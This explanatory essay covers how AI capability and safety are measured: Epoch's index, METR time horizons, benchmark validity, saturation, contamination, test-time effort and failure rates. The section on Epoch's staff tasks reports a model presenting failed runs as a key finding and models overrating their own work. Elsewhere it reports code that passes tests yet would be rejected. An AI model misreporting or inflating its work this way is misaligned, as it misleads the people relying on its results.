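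Those dates are slightly too early for the usual explanation, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, helps to explain the mismatch. It again fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points higher, so there was a jump as well as a change of pace. The earlier analysis required its two lines to meet, which makes a sudden jump look like an earlier change of pace. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early 2024.

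Lewis suspects that the bend comes from the tests because of how designers choose benchmark tasks. To distinguish between the models of their day, they choose tasks those models can do only some of the time. The new benchmarks of 2024 mostly tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have started to give more weight to the skills that were improving fastest.

A shift in the tests could produce the whole acceleration in the index, even if models improved at constant rates. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in reasoning and 5 in everything else. An index that gives reasoning a fifth of the weight will rise by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that share to two-thirds, the index will rise by 15 points a year, a change like the one Epoch AI found. This example is simplified, because the real index is not a simple weighted average, and it needs reasoning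 to improve four times as fast as other skills.

Lewis's evidence is that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. The slopes would be steeper if the new tests were especially good at separating reasoning models, but also if designers had chosen tasks of more uniform difficulty. The finding supports his account, but he calls the case far from conclusive.

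Epoch AI has looked for the acceleration in measures outside the index, and its results fit both explanations. WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. It is a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Lewis would expect no acceleration there, since a single benchmark's mix of tests does not change as an index's can. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restrictive conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

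An index built only from mathematics benchmarks did accelerate. However, all but one of its main benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so the same objection applies. Lewis raises a similar doubt about METR's time horizons, which combine a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI cautions that the measures showing acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models. Lewis does not deny that models became much better at such tasks. The evidence for faster progress is good in those two fields but much weaker for capability in general. A better test would be to give models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of tasks, including many whose answers are hard to check.

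### Stating the theory of capability

Any evaluator who publishes a capability number relies on some theory of what capability is and how it produces test scores. Some researchers into measurement argue that evaluators should state this theory openly, because readers cannot otherwise tell which comparisons the number supports. For the methods discussed here, the options are roughly these:

| What the evaluator assumes | Suitable method | What the results support |
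|---|---|---|
| Capability is the odds of answering a certain kind of question | Rasch model, using benchmarks with equal slopes | Equal steps, but only for questions of that kind |
| One general ability raises all scores along curves of the same shape | The Epoch Capabilities Index | Equal steps, if the shape is right |
| One general ability raises all scores along curves of unknown shape | Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption about shape | Order only |
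| Models have several distinct abilities | Separate indices for each field | Comparisons within each field |

There is a trade-off between the first and third rows. The Rasch model can provide a genuine interval scale, but only of how well AI models answer questions. Mokken scaling relies on weaker statistical assumptions, but it gives no distances. The index lies between the two. Its distances depend on an assumption about shape, and its link to real ability remains uncertain.

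The choice already affects safety decisions. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, Anthropic used its own version in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview that its safety policy requires. That version combined internal and public benchmarks. A developer that tracks capability this way could refit the same scores with several different curves, and again with only the older benchmarks, and report whether any change in the pace of progress remains.

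## Can human working time be the unit of capability?

Epoch's index has an arbitrary unit, so a score of 150 means little without other models' scores for comparison. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, which readers already understand. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

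The task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires to attempt the tasks are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

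About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

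Each model then attempts every task several times. METR records whether it passes and ignores how long it takes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the next step, which fits the same logistic curve that Epoch's index uses:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (h ÷ t)^β. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results.

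Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of 50 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 46 | 92% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 42 | 84% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 16% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 8% | 6% |

In the best fit, h is two hours and β is very close to 1, so the odds of success are two hours divided by the length of the task. A 30-minute task has odds of 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if the slope β were steeper, at 2, the 80% horizon would be one hour.

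A model can pass some tasks as long as its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Results up to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

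In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. By May 2026 this suite was also nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

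In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The new doubling time is between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so the update supports the fast recent pace but is not evidence of further acceleration.

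Results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement, although models are improving on these too. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, but much less well when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

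### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its published margins of error as if the human times were exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the margins of error on individual horizons widened by 14%.

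The horizons themselves are less certain. People differ widely in how long they take to do the same task. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes, or more than four and a half hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after three hours would have needed longer than that to finish. METR leaves these attempts out because, it says, its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons.

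Such errors don't change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. METR uses this argument against critics of its testers. The best-known critic, Nathan Witkin, objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it offered bonuses for speed. On a set of issues from METR's own code, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

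METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Even a large error would change a forecast's dates more than its shape. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold error would shift the dates by about 12 months.

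Witkin replies that the error is unlikely to be the same for every task. Experts can save little time on a task that takes seconds, but they might save a great deal on a long one. Suppose the estimates for the one-hour tasks are correct, but a suitable expert would need only eight hours for the 16-hour tasks. Going from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones would then take three doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.8 months.

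ErnestScribbler points to a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary tester, and real progress would be faster than the published trend. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for them. The doubling time is robust to random errors and to errors that affect all tasks equally, but not to errors that grow with task length.

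### Too few long tasks

The estimates for the best models of early 2026 rested on very little data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well.

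The problem already existed in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons at the time.

The shape of the fitted curve adds more uncertainty. When METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved. Those failures had forced the curve to slope gently, and removing them let it drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

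Lewis suspects that the suite combines two tests, one of single actions that take seconds and one of longer jobs. A longer job needs many actions to go right in a row, so a small gain in reliability produces a large gain in the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of single actions would pass about 35% of jobs made of ten such actions, while one that passes 95% would pass about 60%. Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from single actions to longer jobs. Lewis thinks this could explain the apparent acceleration in time horizons in 2024.

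METR concedes most of this. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, set out the measure's limits for METR (2026) and admitted not knowing whether the true horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was three and a half hours or six and a half. Kwa still defends the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three in any one model's horizon barely changes the slope. This defence is weaker for claims about the past year or two, because they depend on the few long tasks, most of which have only estimated times.

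### Tidy tasks and real work

A computer scores every task in the version 1.1 suite, so the suite leaves out most work that calls for judgement about what a good result looks like. Witkin also lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and little changes unless the model changes it. In its original paper, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", or how far they share the awkward features of real work. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half.

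Computer scoring can also give too much credit. According to METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents write code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but project maintainers would reject roughly half of them.

METR's main reply is that horizons differ between kinds of work but grow exponentially in every kind it has examined. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for software and visual computer use both doubled every 3.6 months, visual computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind.

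Evidence from inside AI companies casts doubt on the equal pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizon for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes, and it grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did.

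Naam's projections are estimates from scores on Epoch's index, not METR measurements, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, slower progress on real work would be a bigger problem for forecasters than a lower level of performance. If real work stays a fixed distance behind the benchmarks, a given ability only reaches daily work later, but if the gap widens, forecasters cannot use the benchmark trend to predict the date.

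### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Many readers think it means that a model can work alone for two hours, but models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

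A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. On the fitted curve in the worked example, the model with a two-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. Even that figure would be unreliable for a real model. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

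People do not succeed every time either. Lewis puts the 50% horizon of METR's human testers at about an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different threshold, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The growth rate can thus depend heavily on the standard of reliability used.

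### Does human time grow exponentially with difficulty?

Lewis has a more basic objection, which would stand even if METR had perfect tasks and testers. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

time taken ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A combination lock shows how this can happen. Each extra dial multiplies the time it takes to try every combination by ten, so a lock with six dials takes 1,000 times as long as one with three. If a burglar became able to open locks with one more dial each year, the time an ordinary person would need to open the hardest lock he could manage would grow tenfold every year. In the same way, AI capability could rise by equal steps while time horizons grew exponentially.

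Research on human test-takers gives this some support. The times people need for a task are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and a difference in ability tends to multiply the time rather than add a fixed number of minutes. The gap between METR's engineers and its outside testers fits this pattern.

Lewis also argues that treating horizons as amounts of capability leads to absurd results. In the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

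The exact numbers are uncertain. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes, and its gain over Opus 4.5 falls to about half of all earlier progress. But the argument does not depend on this pair of models, since any quantity that doubles gains as much in that doubling as in all the time before it. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks more ordinary, at 1.3 doublings compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4 (four minutes) to Opus 4.5.

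The absurdity is only a conflict with intuition, which Lewis admits could be wrong. People perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically, so they may also underrate large differences in ability.

A better test is whether the logarithm of human time tracks how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, as Lewis's account predicts, but it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth in horizons over that period probably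 overstates how much the models improved.

This does not prove that capability grows in equal steps, because Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale is based on the logistic curve, and treating steps on that curve as equal is a convention. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Higher-priced jobs should take longer, and Kwa does not know why models don't succeed less often on them.

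Horizons could also grow exponentially if long tasks were no harder than short ones and merely offered more chances to slip. A model that gets through each minute's worth of work with 99% reliability has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. At 99.5% the horizon is 138 minutes, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If this explanation were complete, a model would pass every task near its horizon about half the time. But GPT-5 always passed some of these tasks and never passed others, so tasks of equal length must differ in difficulty for the model. Even under this explanation, someone would have to decide whether each halving of the error rate counts as an equal step in capability or a doubling of it.

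METR's graph therefore shows how the length of tasks that models can complete has changed. It shows that AI capability is growing exponentially, or steadily, only if we also assume a particular relationship between capability and human time.

### Uses that do not depend on the scale

Time horizons remain useful even if Lewis is right, because many practical questions are about tasks. A software company may want to know when models will be able to complete jobs that take its staff a month, or about 167 working hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take about nine and a half months, until September 2027. METR's original trend pointed to 2030. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the company's work resembles METR's tasks, but it does not require a scale of capability.

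Developers can also use horizons to rank models in a way newcomers can understand, and to set thresholds in advance, such as a rule that any model able to complete a week's work in cybersecurity needs extra safeguards. Anyone who uses a horizon for these purposes should report its success rate, the kind of task and the experience of the people who set the times.

The unit will become harder to use as models improve. METR can time a task only if it can find people able to finish it, and those people become scarcer and more expensive as the tasks get longer. Month-long jobs also usually involve colleagues and feedback from a manager, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months means. There is no human time to measure for problems no available person can solve. As an example, Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover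 general relativity in 1915.

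## How far can a benchmark score be trusted?

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both come from benchmark results, so any fault in the benchmarks carries over into them. The most basic question about a benchmark is how well it measures what its designers want to measure, which is called its construct validity.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. The team filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords and an AI model, then 29 experts made the final selection and annotated it. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The percentages the review reports are approximate, because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample excludes benchmarks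 that companies released without peer review.

### How a benchmark is built

Benchmark designers choose a quality to measure, find tasks that should reveal it, and decide how to score the answers. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the official one exactly.

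About 78% of the benchmarks in the review define what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, so two benchmarks of harmlessness may measure different things.

The choice of tasks also limits how far a score can be trusted. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% take some or all of their questions from whatever data were easy to get. Such data can have hidden peculiarities. For example, competitors in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

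Tasks also require skills that the designers did not mean to test. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to understand the text and do the arithmetic as well as reason. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, so a model can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong format.

Even the wording of a question affects the score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark usually contains only one version of each question, although models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. Repeating the test with the same wording does not remove the resulting error. Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly on average over all reasonable wordings, but the published wording raises its score by five points. Running the benchmark 100 times would give a precise estimate of 75%, which is still five points too high.

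Of the benchmarks in the review, 81% use exact matching to score at least some tasks. This method is easy to run and objective, but it only works for questions with a definite answer. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, and on 100 questions the margin is about 8 points. A two-point lead in either case could easily be luck.

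About a third of the benchmarks compare models with people. Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 60% is poor or excellent. But the baseline depends on who takes the test, just as METR's task times depend on whom it hires.

Designers can check a benchmark by comparing its scores with scores on other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two such checks. Scores on a mathematics benchmark should agree with scores on other mathematics benchmarks (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other skills (discriminant validity). The second check is hard to pass because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Only about half of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review offer any evidence that their benchmark is valid.

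### Saturation

To find out how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best score on each of 60 text benchmarks with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is 1 if the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The formula does not require high scores, so some benchmarks may have a high index because current models all do equally badly on them.

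The figure of nearly half also depends on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had √n, so that a few very large benchmarks would not distort the results. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 90%. The benchmark is treated as having 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points and an index of 0.78, so it counts as saturated. If all 10,000 questions count, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the index is practically zero.

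When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by counting every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking from least to most saturated barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many do.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though this is partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers.

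Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Expert curation seems to delay saturation but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which professional mathematicians wrote.

Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

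Saturation is not always a problem, because on a valid benchmark it may mean that models have mastered the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. A school that needs a model to mark arithmetic homework can use such a benchmark to reject weak models, even if the scores can't identify the best one.

### Contamination

The main reason to hide test data is to prevent contamination, which happens when a model's training data contain the test questions, their answers or closely related material. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on text from across the internet.

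The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a prominent recent case. Models must fix real bugs from open-source projects, and a program tests each fix. Because the projects are public, a model may have seen the code during training, including the programmers' original fix. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis which found that scores increasingly reflected this exposure rather than general coding ability.

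OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The two problems can reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that is too narrow to accept another model's equally good fix. METR found that the tests also pass fixes that maintainers would reject.

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination had probably raised the original scores.

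Keeping a benchmark's questions secret gives limited protection, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT that together exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. Developers can also fit their models to a test without seeing the questions. If they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a well-known benchmark, their methods will gradually come to suit that benchmark especially well.

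### Effort at test time

A score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability in a test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored from 38.6% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on its reasoning effort and on whether the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests.

Allowing more attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the model has an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten tries.

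Such differences make models hard to compare. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, argues that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is defensible if products such as ChatGPT also preserve reasoning. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart showed this score beside those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

The Remote Labor Index has the same problem. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), so better models may explain only part of the rise.

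Many researchers do not report these conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21% say whether reasoning was switched on. In the typical paper, the models tested were about 10 points behind the best available one on Epoch's index, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace. The gap was only 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so wrong guesses about test dates may explain part of the 10-point gap.

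Yet an estimated 52% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader may therefore conclude that AI cannot diagnose a disease when the researchers tested only an older model without tools. Small handicaps in a test set-up can also compound. If nine of them each independently reduced performance by 5%, the model would perform at only 63% of its full ability.

A benchmark score should be reported with the cost of achieving it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 office tasks on which Claude Fable 5 came first at more than $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. A company with 10,000 such tasks would pay at least $310,000 to use Claude Fable 5 and about $400 to use DeepSeek V4 Flash. The cost should also be dated, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate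 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year.

Knowing how long each model took sometimes makes scores easier to compare. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so Astra was both better and faster. When the better model is slower or more expensive, the choice depends on how much time and money the user can spend. But someone testing for dangerous abilities should use the strongest set-up available, because a weak one could miss them.

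### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, published in October, for six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but everything they produced would have needed revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made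 a simple one.

In November, Hong reported a new round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two score about the same on Epoch's index, but Fable averaged 82% on the staff tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, so Epoch AI could not just leave the grading to models.

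Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Designers often choose tasks that distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people. They also favour easily graded tasks, and developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. In the October test, models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement.

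The absence of any passes is less striking given that Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show few passes. The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest ones, so a score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the work is done.

The 17-point gap may also reflect Epoch's work more than real work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering.

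### What better design can repair

Designers can fix many of these faults. They can use more questions, word each one in several ways, publish margins of error, and compare results on old and new questions to detect contamination. To stop arithmetic slips from affecting a test of reasoning, they can let a model give its answer as a formula and have a computer calculate the result. Evaluators can report the model version, settings, tools and cost. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this purpose.

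Independent reviews can also help. Epoch AI began reviewing other organisations' benchmarks in October 2026. In one batch of eight, it graded one verified and three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them was public (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Some of the repairs conflict. Replacing old questions keeps a benchmark from saturating and limits contamination, but scores on the new questions can't be compared directly with last year's, so designers have to retest some older models to link the two versions. Realistic tasks usually need expert graders, who are slow and expensive, so realistic tests tend to have few tasks and large margins of error.

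Better design also can't determine which tasks should count. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five test questions. More benchmarks could fill the gaps, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each occupation gets. Kan and colleagues reject weighting occupations by their share of the economy and leave out government and real estate, because they want to track the fields where the most advanced models will matter most.

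## Can safety be measured by how often a system fails?

Safety may have a natural unit, unlike capability, because people can count accidents. An airline can count crashes per million flights, and a hospital can count wrong doses per thousand prescriptions. A failure rate is the probability of a defined harm in a defined amount of use. It has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one system fails half as often as another.

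Older industries already set safety targets as failure rates. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for serious damage to a reactor core is less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. In the same yearly terms, the aviation limit is about one in 114,000 for an airliner flying continuously.

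### Nines of safety

Very small probabilities are hard to read. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Nines of safety* (2021), proposed counting the nines in the probability that nothing goes wrong. A 90% chance of safety is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In general,

nines of safety = −log₁₀(failure rate)

so a failure rate of 0.5% is 2.3 nines. Certain failure scores zero, and perfect safety would take infinitely many nines.

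The number of nines depends on how many people face the risk and for how long. An assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers has four nines of safety (99.99%) per answer. Someone who asks it 1,000 questions has a 9.5% chance of getting dangerous advice at least once, which is about one nine. Similarly, an AI agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious error in each hour of work has three nines on a one-hour job but only 1.6 on a 27-hour job. Failure rates per task will therefore rise as people give agents longer jobs, unless the rate per hour falls.

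Nines are a logarithm of the failure rate, much as Thomson's 1848 temperature scale is a logarithm of the modern one. Going from two nines (99% reliability) to three (99.9%) prevents nine failures in every 1,000 uses, while going from three to four prevents less than one. The plain failure rate is more useful to anyone who has to pay for the damage, because the expected damage is proportional to it. Nines are more convenient for comparing systems whose failure rates differ a thousandfold, but doubling the nines from two to four cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100, not by half.

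A reader of a forum post about *Nines of safety* preferred logarithmic odds, the logarithm of the chance of safety divided by the chance of failure. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of targets from several industries, also uses logarithmic odds. Nines and logarithmic odds are nearly equal when failures are rare, but they differ for systems that usually fail. A 90% failure rate is 0.05 nines, close to the 0 nines of certain failure, but −0.95 in logarithmic odds.

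### How many tests a low rate takes

A system that gets through 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand clean tests show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests instead.

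Few developers could afford this much testing for long tasks. Running Claude Fable 5 on the office tasks cost more than $31 per task, so three million runs would cost over $93 million. Demonstrating aviation's failure rate of one in a billion per hour by flying would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

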